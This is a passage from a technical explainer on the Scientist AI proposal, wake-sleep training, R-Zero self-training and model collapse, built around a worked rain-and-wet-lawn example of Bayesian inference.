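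The Scientist AI proposal is meant to prevent overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for fitting the data, and if several theories fit equally well, the model can put all its belief in one of them. The proposal would keep all the plausible theories and average over them. If one theory gives an action no chance of causing harm and an equally good one gives it a 40% chance, the inference machine should learn to answer 20%. Most earlier work on Bayesian neural networks tried to spread probability over a network's weights. Here a single network would generate many causal theories that people could inspect.

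Averaging helps with errors on which the theories disagree, but it can't correct an error they all share. If no theory in the sample includes sprinklers, every wet lawn in the synthetic data will be due to rain or dew, and on a street full of sprinklers the inference machine will confidently attribute the wet lawns to those causes. The reply therefore depends on the world model covering the plausible theories well, which is the search problem again. Bengio and colleagues say that getting neural networks to represent this kind of uncertainty properly still needs research.

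### Theories selected by the network they train

To weigh a theory, the system needs the likelihood, P(data | theory). Theories and data usually cover only some aspects of the world, so computing the likelihood means summing over everything that neither covers. This is the same kind of sum that made p(W) difficult, and in practice the inference machine may have to estimate it. If it does, theories generate the data that train the inference machine, and the machine's estimates in turn help to select the theories.

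Bengio and colleagues expect this to work against theories that require a lot of compute for inference. A very detailed theory gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and an inference machine with limited compute will often fail to find them, so it will underestimate the likelihood. They see this as a benefit. Quantum physics describes molecules more accurately than chemistry does, but its equations are unusable for large ones, so the system, like scientists, would come to prefer chemistry for those and biology for still larger systems.

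The loop could also suppress a correct theory that the inference machine hasn't learned to use. Suppose two theories have equal priors and true likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02, so the first should get 80% of the posterior probability. If the inference machine finds only a tenth of the first theory's likelihood, that theory's share drops to 0.008/0.028, or 29%. The world model then generates fewer examples from it, so the inference machine trains less on the theory it already handles badly. Similarly, in the lawn example, a network that overlooked rain caused the generative model to lower p(R) from 0.20 to 0.04.

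With unlimited compute, the inference machine would estimate every likelihood correctly and the loop would do no harm. The 2025 argument for convergence describes that limit but doesn't establish that a system with poor early estimates will reach it.

### Statements, queries and the Predictor

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reorganized the design around a single network, the Predictor, which estimates the probabilities of statements in natural language, mathematics or code. A complete causal world model is now a longer-term aim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that they expect to extract pieces of such a model from the system as it explains its answers.

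The Predictor trains on contextualized data, which presents direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. Nearly everything else appears as a communication act, a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", even though the claim itself is false. If the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, a model trained to imitate text would repeat the claim more often, while the Predictor should mainly learn more about the people who make it.

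A query is a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is the statement to evaluate. The Predictor outputs Q(y|x), a number between 0 and 1. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. The lawn question becomes Q("it rained" | "the grass is wet"), and the reverse question is also valid. Statements can be negated or joined by "and", so even a modest vocabulary produces an enormous number of queries. Bengio and colleagues limit the length of the queries but otherwise allow a very broad range.

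The target is P_n, the posterior given a fixed dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that satisfies

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

so the only way to reach zero is to answer every query as the posterior would. They don't give a formula for J. Records in the dataset come with an answer, since the system treats them as true. Most other statements have no label, and only their connections to the records and to each other can show that a probability is wrong.

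In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described conclusions that can be deduced from the data as another source of labels. Training can include only the conclusions that existing algorithms and computers can reach. He thinks a powerful network might generalize to harder ones, and that if it doesn't, the worst result, given enough data and compute, is that it answers "unknown" to questions it could have settled.

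### What the Explainer adds

A second component, the Explainer, takes a query and proposes other statements that may help answer it. These are latent statements, meaning the dataset doesn't establish whether they are true. The Explainer can also propose how they depend on each other, for example as steps in a proof. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each statement.

Suppose the dataset records that a neighbour said it rained last night. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the claim itself, "it rained last night", among the latent statements. The Predictor must now estimate the probability of rain (0.2), the probability that the neighbour would report rain after a rainy night (say 0.8) and the probability of the same report after a dry one (say 0.1). Together these determine the probability of the record:

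0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Training the Predictor to explain the record adjusts all three estimates, so the Predictor learns about rain from data that contain only statements about rain. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this matters most for subjects such as psychology and history, where there is little data besides what people have said.

The Explainer can also help after training. Asked whether the neighbour will report rain, given wet grass, the Predictor can answer directly or average over the latent statement:

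0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.58

In reweighted wake-sleep, the inference network proposes causes and the generative model scores them. The Explainer only proposes what to consider, and the Predictor assigns the probabilities. If those probabilities are all consistent, the Explainer's choice can't change the final answer, because averaging over rain gives the same result as averaging over sprinklers. A good choice only makes the answer easier to reach. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore argue that this component, which they call the generator, doesn't need to be as trustworthy as the Predictor that checks its proposals.

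A real Predictor will not be perfectly consistent, so the choice may matter. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured the consistency of seven current language models that had no Scientist AI training. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log, and directly estimated the probability of an event. In separate conversations, it estimated the probabilities needed to calculate the same answer by averaging over a latent cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. The largest average gap, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 0.37 in log-odds, which is about nine percentage points near 50%.

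Averaging over latent causes did not always improve the answer. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was very different from its average, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error in such cases. The test supplied the latent causes, so Potash's results don't measure how well an Explainer would choose them. The results suggest that adding an Explainer to a Predictor that estimates the latent statements poorly could make its answers worse.

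Another concern is that nobody labels latent statements, so the network could in theory start using "it rained" to mean something slightly different, such as "people think it rained". When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named this possibility. He had arguments against it but could not rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use a statement. Bengio and colleagues later argued that a statement must keep its normal meaning to fit all the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions in the data, but they present this as an assumption to test.

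### Questions about interventions

Some questions are about what would happen if someone changed the world. If a gardener wets the lawn with a hose, the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain. The standard notation for such an intervention is do(), and in the lawn example

P(R | W) = 0.69, but P(R | do(W)) = 0.20

The Predictor must learn this distinction for its own published answers. An election forecast may influence voters, so the system must be able to estimate the result given that it publishes a particular forecast. Publishing the forecast can affect only later events. These questions are also part of the argument that the Predictor will not acquire goals.

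Bengio and colleagues suggest generating interventional questions from sampled causal subgraphs, small pieces of a causal model. They don't describe the procedure, but it could resemble generating a fantasy in wake-sleep training. Given a subgraph in which rain wets the grass, a program would cut that link, set the grass to wet, written do(W), and simulate the weather as usual. This would produce a question about the intervention and a correct answer under the model. They also suggest constructing simple situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset.

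Fornasiere and colleagues give these questions a larger role, with every training question asking what would happen if the Predictor gave a specified answer, whether or not it actually would. They say that answering such counterfactual questions accurately is still an open problem.

### Training queries and users' queries

Users will not ask questions with the same frequencies as the training process does. If λ is the distribution of queries after deployment, the accuracy argument needs the Predictor to be right on queries drawn from λ, while training averages its loss over π. Bengio and colleagues bridge the gap with an assumption, numbered 4.13 in their paper. As training time t increases, there is a tolerance δ_t that shrinks to zero such that

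λ(queries where |Q_t(y|x) − P_n(y|x)| > δ_t) → 0

The Predictor becomes arbitrarily accurate on almost all user queries. The Scientist AI proposal uses this result to prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For instance, if the Predictor assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%, its error exceeds five percentage points. Once δ_t falls below five percentage points, such errors can occur only on a share of user queries that shrinks toward zero.

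The assumption is reasonable in the limit. If training brings J to zero, the requirements on J imply that the Predictor converges to the posterior on every query, and the assumption follows for a fixed λ. Actual training stops earlier, so the difference between π and λ matters. Suppose one kind of question makes up 0.1% of training queries but 10% of users' queries, and the Predictor has a loss of 1 on these questions and 0 on all others. Its average loss would be 0.001 in training but 0.1 for users, a hundred times higher. Bengio and colleagues give no general bound on how far π and λ may differ.

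### What the proposal leaves open

The 2026 paper sets out what a Scientist AI must satisfy and leaves most of the construction to later work.

| Part | Requirement | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualized data | Separate facts from communication acts | The algorithm that sorts them |
| Training queries | Cover questions about harm, without favouring one of two equally likely futures | How to generate and select the queries |
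| Objective J | Zero only at the posterior | A formula, and a way to compute it |
| Explainer | Propose relevant statements, including any claim in a communication act | Its training objective |
| Interventional queries | Teach the effects of publishing an answer | Which model supplies the subgraphs, and how to choose among them |

The paper's appendices contain further safety arguments and replies to objections, but no algorithm for generating queries. For the Explainer, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train a network to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer. But the Explainer needs a query before it can start, so this proposal doesn't explain where queries come from. Fornasiere and colleagues come closer to describing a proposer. They expect their generator to produce insightful questions and identify meaningless ones, but they don't explain how it would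 learn to do so.

None of these documents reports an experiment with a Scientist AI. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether ordinary language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the Scientist AI itself is under way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio outlined two ways to begin: training models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuning an existing frontier model on contextualized data. Fine-tuning would show sooner whether the method makes a capable model more honest, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to training from scratch.

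## What happens when the model that writes the questions changes

Whichever way LawZero starts, a Scientist AI would probably train partly on questions from a model that is itself still learning, as a Helmholtz machine does. Researchers disagree about how much this undermines training. A changing question-writer can cause three separate problems:

- **Unrealistic fantasies.** Early in training, the model's fantasies may look nothing like real observations, so the inference network practises on the wrong questions.
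- **Stale answers.** When the model changes, the correct answers change too, and a network that learned the old ones is out of date.
- **Feedback.** The network's answers help to train the model, so an error in the network can become an error in the model and then in the next round of questions.

Unrealistic fantasies usually become less of a problem as the model learns. The lawn model initially generates wet grass on 26% of mornings, compared with 50% in reality, and one wake phase raises this to 39%. The exception is a model that stops producing some kind of observation, as in the experiment with 20 clusters. Stale answers and feedback are harder to tell apart because they occur together in wake-sleep.

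### Stale answers and feedback on the lawn

Suppose a meteorologist corrects the model's p(R) from 0.20 to 0.36. The network still gives rain a probability of 0.69 when the grass is wet, but the correct answer is now 0.83. The correction did not depend on the network's output, so a long enough sleep phase removes this error completely.

In wake-sleep, the network's own answers move p(R), from 0.20 to 0.36 in the one-cycle calculation. If the network never trains again, p(R) stays there, and the model predicts wet grass on

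0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.39

of mornings, however many real mornings it trains on, when the true figure is 0.50.

The table shows p(R) after each wake phase for three amounts of retraining. In the middle column, each sleep phase stops when the network has moved halfway to the correct answers.

| Wake phase | No retraining | Halfway | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
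| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Halfway retraining keeps the network somewhat out of date. Here it leads to the same result as full retraining but takes about twice as many cycles.

If a network can't represent the right answer, its error can become a permanent error in the model, even with unlimited sleep. Suppose its design caps the probability it gives rain at 0.80, though it is exact when the grass is dry. Then p(R) stops at 0.44, and the model predicts wet grass on 45% of mornings. Under that model, the correct probability of rain given wet grass is 0.88, but the network still gives 0.80.

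### When wake-sleep converges

The usual way to prove that training converges is to find one quantity that every step reduces. Wake-sleep has no obvious quantity of this kind because its two phases reduce different KL divergences. Ikeda (1999) writes in *Two related subjects of the EM algorithm* that it is unclear whether wake-sleep converges in general, and that people had believed it does because it resembles EM, though the two algorithms differ. Kim and colleagues note that wake-sleep performs well in practice.

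The question was open even for a very simple case. Neal and Dayan (1996), in *Factor Analysis Using Delta-Rule Wake-Sleep Learning*, applied wake-sleep to factor analysis, which explains correlations between measurements by hidden factors. An example is a set of exam marks that all depend on one underlying ability. With a single factor z, the generative model and the network are

x = g z + noise (generative model)

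z = r · x + noise with variance s² (inference network)

where x is the list of measurements, and g and r are lists of weights. Neal and Dayan were interested in the method as a model of learning in the brain's cortex, because both parts need only the delta rule.

Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara, in *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, later proved that the single-factor case converges. They couldn't find a quantity that always falls during training, so they tracked KL(q||p), assuming infinitely small steps. Changes to the generative model or to r never increase it, but changes to s² sometimes do.

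To see why, take a single measurement with g = 1 and a noise variance of 1. The posterior variance of z is then 0.5 for every x. Suppose the network starts with r = 0, so it predicts zero whatever the measurement. Its average squared error is 1, and the sleep phase moves s² toward 1 because, for a fixed r, the average KL(p||q) is lowest when s² equals that error. KL(q||p) is lowest at s² = 0.5 however poor the predictions are. If s² is currently 0.7, the sleep phase raises it, which increases KL(q||p).

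This setback is temporary, because the weights r converge to their correct value (0.5 in the example) whatever s² does, and at that point the same s² minimizes both divergences. Ikeda and colleagues also considered a version that "sleeps well", in which each sleep phase continues until the network stops changing, as with full retraining on the lawn. This turns wake-sleep into generalized EM, a standard procedure in which each step only has to improve the model, not fully optimize it, and it converges to the maximum likelihood solution.

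Both results depend on the network being able to represent the model's posterior. Ikeda and colleagues broke this condition by passing the network's prediction through a nonlinear function that the true posterior doesn't contain. The two divergences then had their minima in different places, and wake-sleep no longer converged to the maximum likelihood solution. The network that can't go above 0.80 is a simpler case of the same problem.

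Vértes and Sahani were concerned that restricted networks may bias the model and even prevent convergence, so they changed what the network outputs. Their network estimates the posterior averages of many random nonlinear functions of the hidden causes. With enough functions, these averages can describe a posterior of almost any shape. The sleep phase trains the network to predict the averages and also determines how to combine them into the gradients that the wake phase needs. Vértes and Sahani report that this method outperformed the leading methods of the time on synthetic data, patches of natural images and MNIST.

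The theory is fairly reassuring for a flexible inference network that gets plenty of sleep-phase training. But the convergence proof covers only one linear model, and the argument for thorough sleep-phase training assumes that the network reaches its optimum before the model changes again, which a large neural network may never do. Neither result applies to a language model that writes questions for a reward.

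### R-Zero and its falling label accuracy

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on what happens in such a system. It starts with two copies of the same language model, one as proposer and one as solver. It uses no human-written problems and no Python interpreter to check the answers.

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. It writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share a of the answers agrees with the most common answer, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, which is highest when half of them agree. Problems that resemble others in the same batch lose some of this reward.
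2. The proposer writes 8,000 candidate problems. R-Zero keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and uses the most common answer as the label.
3. The solver trains on these problems for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The main danger here is that the solver's mistakes feed back into its training. If the solver usually makes the same mistake on a problem, that mistake becomes the label, and training then rewards the solver for repeating it. The reward also steers the proposer toward problems on which the solver's answers differ, where a majority vote is least reliable. Stale labels are a much smaller problem, because the current solver labels a new set of problems in every round.

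Huang and colleagues measured this by taking 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The problems also became harder. The solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly, but only 47% of those from the third. A second check, which used answers from Google's Gemini as the reference, gave figures 8 to 14 percentage points lower. The exact accuracy is therefore uncertain, but both checks show a large decline.

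The table shows the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks, in percent, for three sizes of the Qwen3 base model. The last column gives the share of labels for the largest model that Gemini judged correct.

| Solver steps | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Correct labels (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – |
| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
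| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. All three models eventually declined, the larger ones later than the smaller, but at step 60 they were still well above where they started. Training the proposer also helped, since the 4B model reached only 45.0 when an untrained proposer wrote the problems.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. The smallest model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when 48.8% of its labels were correct. They suggest that training a model only on data it generated may also reduce variety or amplify the model's biases. In support of this, removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the 4B model's score from 49.1 to 45.8.

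However, the comparison between sizes doesn't rule out wrong labels as the cause of the decline. Label accuracy fell at about the same rate in all three models, but it may take more wrong labels to lower a larger model's score. The timing of the decline is also somewhat uncertain, because the smallest model lost only 0.2 points in the second round and the 1.7B model recovered 1.3 points in the last.

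Another experiment suggests that damage can begin before the score falls. Huang and colleagues took the 4B solver after each round and trained it further on human-labelled problems. The solver from the second round then scored 51.3, compared with 49.0 for a model trained only on the human labels. After the third round the advantage shrank to 0.6 points, even though the solver's score before the further training had just reached its peak. The 8B model's advantage instead grew to 3.7 points after the third round.

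Results were worse when one model both wrote and solved the questions. The score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by step 60, and the share of correct labels dropped from 63% to 34%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it has written. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its Python checks keep the solver's mistakes from becoming labels.

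### Whether the decline is inevitable

A small amount of human data seems to help. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero and found that the variety of its questions, measured by pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but mostly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more different pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, apparently because of their length rather than because they required deeper reasoning.

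Their own system, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question. The examples come from a pool containing 1% or 5% of a 232,000-question collection, and the solver trains on the same pool. The questions then stayed stable in length and variety. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
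|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain comes from steadier questions. The solver is also given the correct answers to thousands of human-written problems, which would help even if the proposer never changed. SPICE, a system that takes its questions and answers from existing documents, scored 51.4 with the 4B model and 55.4 with the 8B model, so another source of reliable answers works about as well.

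Performance did not decline in *MM-Zero* (2026), which uses no external data to train models that interpret images. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. Average accuracy was still improving after five rounds, when it reached 56.6%. Five rounds is not many, but all three R-Zero models had begun to decline before then.

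### Model collapse

The decline that Huang and colleagues describe resembles model collapse, in which generative models trained on the output of earlier ones gradually deteriorate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the term widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding that rare events disappear from the model's output and its behaviour becomes much narrower.

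Rare events disappear by chance. If an event happens on 1% of mornings, a sample of 100 mornings has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns by counting from a sample that misses the event gives it zero probability, and so will every later model that trains only on that model's output.

Estimates of how often common events happen also drift. Suppose each generation of a model uses 1,000 mornings to estimate how often grass is wet. If the mornings are real and half of them are wet, the typical error is 1.6 percentage points. If each generation learns only from mornings that the previous one generated, the errors build up, and the typical error reaches about 15 points after 100 generations. Eventually the model will produce only wet mornings or only dry ones.

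Later researchers have mostly studied how much real data is needed to stop this. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, but it is less severe if real data accumulate in the training set instead of being replaced. Keeping old data also helps greatly in the lawn example. If each generation adds its 1,000 mornings to all the earlier ones, starting with 1,000 real mornings, the typical error never exceeds about 2 points.

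Researchers disagree more about small fixed shares of real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, argues that even 1% changes the nature of the problem. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares are not enough and that earlier work underestimated how much human data is needed. They can both be right, because a small share can stop the error from growing but still leave it large. In the lawn example, the typical error stops growing at about 11 points if 1% of each generation's mornings are real, and at about 4 points if 10% are. Even 4 points is more than twice the error of training on real mornings alone.

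Whether a model has collapsed therefore depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a strict one, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Both mixtures on the lawn meet this definition, though neither model deteriorates indefinitely. A self-training system could also improve on its starting point and still count as collapsed. *Context Collapse* summarizes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

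Training on generated data doesn't always make models worse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners can settle on a well-structured dataset. The result applies to linear networks, and the researchers say they still need to extend it to nonlinear ones. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that most existing theory covers either purely synthetic training or restricted cases with a growing supply of real data, so it is unclear how widely the pessimistic or optimistic results apply.

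None of these results applies directly to wake-sleep, because its generative model trains on real observations rather than on generated ones, as in model collapse. The model's errors therefore can't build up from one generation to the next in the same way. DreamCoder has a similar safeguard, because its library grows only from solutions to real tasks.

Real observations don't prevent feedback, though, because the network still has to supply their causes. That is how p(R) could stick at 0.36. The Scientist AI could have the same problem if its inference machine estimates the likelihoods used to choose between theories. R-Zero is less protected than either because it has neither real observations nor an independent check on its answers.

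### Remedies for stale networks

The most direct remedy is more sleep training for each wake phase. This works in the lawn example, and Ikeda and colleagues' argument gives a general reason to expect it to work when the network can represent the posterior. No amount of sleep training helps the network that can't go above 0.80. Completing every sleep phase can also waste compute. Halfway retraining needed about twice as many cycles to bring p(R) to 0.48, but it would still use less compute overall if a complete sleep phase took much more than twice as much as a halfway one.

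Systems like R-Zero also give the proposer or solver time to catch up with the other. R-Few trains the solver for ten steps after every five for the proposer, because a single update hardly changes the solver's ability. The solver's measured accuracy drops sharply whenever new questions are introduced, then recovers. This recovery is less reassuring than it would be in wake-sleep, where more sleep-phase training brings the inference network closer to the model's posterior. When the solver supplies its own labels, more training may only make it more confident in its mistakes.

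Replay keeps real problems in the training set, which helps if the new questions have become unrealistic. A stored program that reproduces its examples will always do so, even if a later version of the library makes another program more probable. But stored probabilities become outdated when the model changes, so memoised wake-sleep stores explanations and recalculates their probabilities under the current model.

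Old fantasies can also remain useful if training corrects for the change in the model. The original lawn model produced 180 wet mornings with rain for every 80 without. When p(R) rises from 0.20 to 0.36, rain becomes 1.8 times as common and dry nights 0.8 times as common. Weighting the old fantasies by these factors gives 324 wet mornings with rain for every 64 without. This puts the probability of rain on a wet morning almost exactly at the new correct answer of 0.83, without drawing any new fantasies. The method would fail if the new model produced some event that the old one never did, because there would be nothing to reweight.

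A more radical solution is to give the network the model itself as an input. For the lawn, the network would receive p(R), p(W|R) and p(W|not R) along with the state of the grass. If it trained on enough different values of these probabilities, it would in effect learn Bayes' rule. When p(R) changed from 0.20 to 0.36, its answer would change from 0.69 to 0.83 without retraining.

Ko and Domke's network works this way for a range of statistical models. It receives a list with one entry for the prior and one for the likelihood of each observation. Each entry gives the type of distribution, such as Gaussian, and its parameters. The network converts every entry to a common format, lets the entries influence each other, adds them up and turns the sum into a Gaussian approximation of the posterior. For each training example, the training procedure draws a new model and then a fantasy from it, consisting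 of a cause and observations.

The network has 4.55 million parameters and was trained on models with up to 16 hidden quantities and 256 observations. Ko and Domke compare it with five other approaches, most of which allow only some parts of the model to change without retraining. The main exception, Masked Language Inference, takes the model as program text, but it must be fitted to each task to match the accuracy of a long Markov chain. Ko and Domke report that their network reaches that accuracy after importance sampling, with a fraction of the computation.

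This is the most complete remedy for drift, but only while the changing model stays within the range that the network trained on. A new type of likelihood requires a small additional component and more training. The observations must also be independent given the hidden quantities, and a single Gaussian can't represent a posterior with two peaks. The greatest obstacle for wake-sleep is that its generative model is often a neural network with millions of weights, which doesn't reduce to a short list of standard distributions. A network that took all those weights as input would have to learn from an enormous variety of models, and choosing which models to include would be another question about π.

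### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these studies isolates the three problems in a large system. One way to do so would be to choose a large generative model whose posteriors a slow algorithm can compute exactly, and train it on data from a simulator with known causes. Researchers could then compare ordinary wake-sleep with three altered versions, at several model sizes and with different amounts of sleep:

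- To remove feedback, the wake phase would use causes from the exact algorithm instead of the network's.
- To remove unrealistic fantasies, the network would train on real observations, with causes drawn from the model's exact posterior.
- To test for lasting effects of stale answers, a new network would train from scratch on fantasies from the finished model, for comparison with the one that had followed the model throughout.

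If the changing model only slows learning, ordinary wake-sleep should catch up with the altered versions as the amount of sleep increases. If feedback does permanent damage, the version with exact causes should stay ahead however long the others train.

To test the effect of self-written questions separately, researchers could save all the problems from an ordinary R-Zero run and train a second solver on them in the same order, but with correct answers in place of the majority vote. They would have to remove ambiguous problems from both runs and continue training well past step 60. If the second solver kept improving, wrong labels caused the decline. If it also declined, the problems themselves must have become less useful.

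## Whether self-made questions favour what is already easy

Even if every problem in an R-Zero run had a correct answer, the problems could still be poor practice. A common worry is that a system that writes its own questions will mostly produce ones it can already answer. This could happen in two ways. A generative model produces fantasies in proportion to their probability under the model, so the inference network trains often on common cases and hardly ever on rare ones. A proposer that learns from rewards writes whatever is rewarded most, so if it were rewarded for every question the solver got right, it could keep producing trivial questions such as 1 + 1.

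Trivial questions are easy to spot, and designers can choose a reward that discourages them. Missing rare cases is harder to notice, because a network can do very badly on them while its average loss is very low.

### What a low average loss can hide

Suppose that queries fall into classes, and that class c makes up a share π_c of training and has an average loss of L_c. If training has brought the overall average down to ε or less, then

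π_1 L_1 + π_2 L_2 + … ≤ ε

When the loss is a KL divergence, none of these terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. It follows that

L_c ≤ ε / π_c

If ε = 0.0001 nats, a class with a 1% share of training can have a loss of at most 0.01 nats. If the correct answers in that class are certain, the network typically gives them a probability of 99% or more. A class that makes up one query in a million can have a loss of 100 nats, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

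This is an upper limit. The actual loss may be far lower, since what a network learns from common questions often carries over to rare ones, but the average loss doesn't show whether this has happened. To guarantee a loss of 0.01 on the one-in-a-million class, training would have to reduce the overall average to 0.00000001, ten thousand times lower than before. Raising the class's share to 1% gives the same guarantee at the original average. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI's training queries to cover questions about harm, even if they are rare in ordinary data.

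### Which choices change the correct answers

Making a rare kind of question more common doesn't change its correct answer if the selection depends only on the observation. Of 1,000 nights from the original lawn model, 260 end with wet grass and 740 with dry. Discarding 480 of the dry-grass nights at random leaves 260 of each. It still rained on 180 of the 260 wet-grass nights, so the correct probability of rain given wet grass is still 0.69.

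Selecting hidden causes is riskier. Suppose a designer wants more training examples with rain and simulates it on half of all nights instead of a fifth. Out of 1,000 nights, 450 have rain and wet grass, and 50 have wet grass without rain. A network trained on these examples will learn to give rain a probability of 0.9 when the grass is wet.

Importance weights can correct this. Each example receives the weight

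p(z) / r(z)

where r(z) is the probability with which the designer simulated that cause. Rainy nights get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and dry nights 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 450 examples then count as 180 and the 50 as 80, so the answer is 0.69 again.

The weights also restore the original balance between wet and dry lawns, so wet ones again make up 26% of the total. The network trains on more separate rainy examples, but they don't count for more overall. A designer who wants to emphasize wet lawns can multiply the weight of every wet example by the same number without changing any answer. Extreme choices still cause trouble. If the designer simulates rain on 99% of nights, each dry night has a weight of 80, and a handful of them dominate the training.

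*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the freedom to choose observations. For each training example, a simulator draws the hidden causes from the prior. A policy network then selects measurements one at a time, and an inference network estimates the causes from the results. The policy network receives only the earlier measurements, never the causes, so its choices do not change the correct posteriors.

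The policy earns more reward when its measurements raise the probability that the inference network assigns to the true causes. Huang and colleagues prove that, on average, the objective it maximizes can't exceed the information the measurements provide. The gap between the two is the inference network's error, KL(p||q). A policy therefore can't gain, on average, from measurements that make the network confident and wrong.

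### Generative flow networks

Generative flow networks, one of the methods proposed for training the Scientist AI, do not require a designer to correct for the choice of causes, as importance weighting does. Such a network builds an object z in steps, for example a molecule one fragment at a time. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a given score R(z), called its reward. If the reward is p(x,z) for some observation x, a network that achieves this samples from the posterior.

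Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, measure the network's error on one sequence of steps as

δ = log[R(z) P_B] − log[Z P_F]

P_F is the probability that the network takes these steps, and Z is its running estimate of the sum of all rewards. Several sequences may lead to the same object, and P_B divides the object's reward among them. The training loss is δ². When δ is zero for every sequence, the network samples each object with probability proportional to its reward.

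In the lawn example there is only one step, so P_B is 1 and P_F is the network's probability for the cause. Given wet grass, the rewards are 0.18 for rain and 0.08 for no rain. If the network gives each a probability of 0.5 and Z is correct at 0.26, then δ is log(0.18/0.13) = 0.33 for rain and log(0.08/0.13) = −0.49 for no rain. The positive value means the network samples rain too rarely. Both errors can be zero only if the network gives rain a probability of 0.69.

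That holds whether rain makes up 50% or 99% of the training samples, because each sample comes with its own target. The sampling frequencies affect only how quickly the network reaches it.

Two limitations remain. Training requires the value of p(x,z), which many simulators can't supply. The bound from the previous calculation also applies to δ², so a cause that hardly ever appears in training can still have a very large error.

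### A teacher that finds the student's errors

Kim and colleagues train a second generative flow network, the teacher, to produce samples on which the main network, the student, has large errors. Apart from a small constant, the teacher's reward for an object is

R_T(z) = w × δ² × R(z)^α

where δ is the student's error. The factor w is 20 if the student samples the object too rarely and 1 otherwise. The exponent α, usually 0.5, directs the teacher toward objects that are probable under the target as well as badly learned.

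In the lawn example with α = 0, the teacher's reward is 20 × 0.106 = 2.1 for proposing rain and 0.24 for proposing no rain, so it would propose rain 90% of the time. The reward for proposing rain shrinks as the student's error on rain shrinks. The student trains on a mixture of the teacher's samples, its own samples and, in most of the experiments, stored samples.

A similar but simpler method is to store samples and replay those with large errors, but replay can only repeat what training has already found. The teacher can generalize from known errors to objects that neither network has produced.

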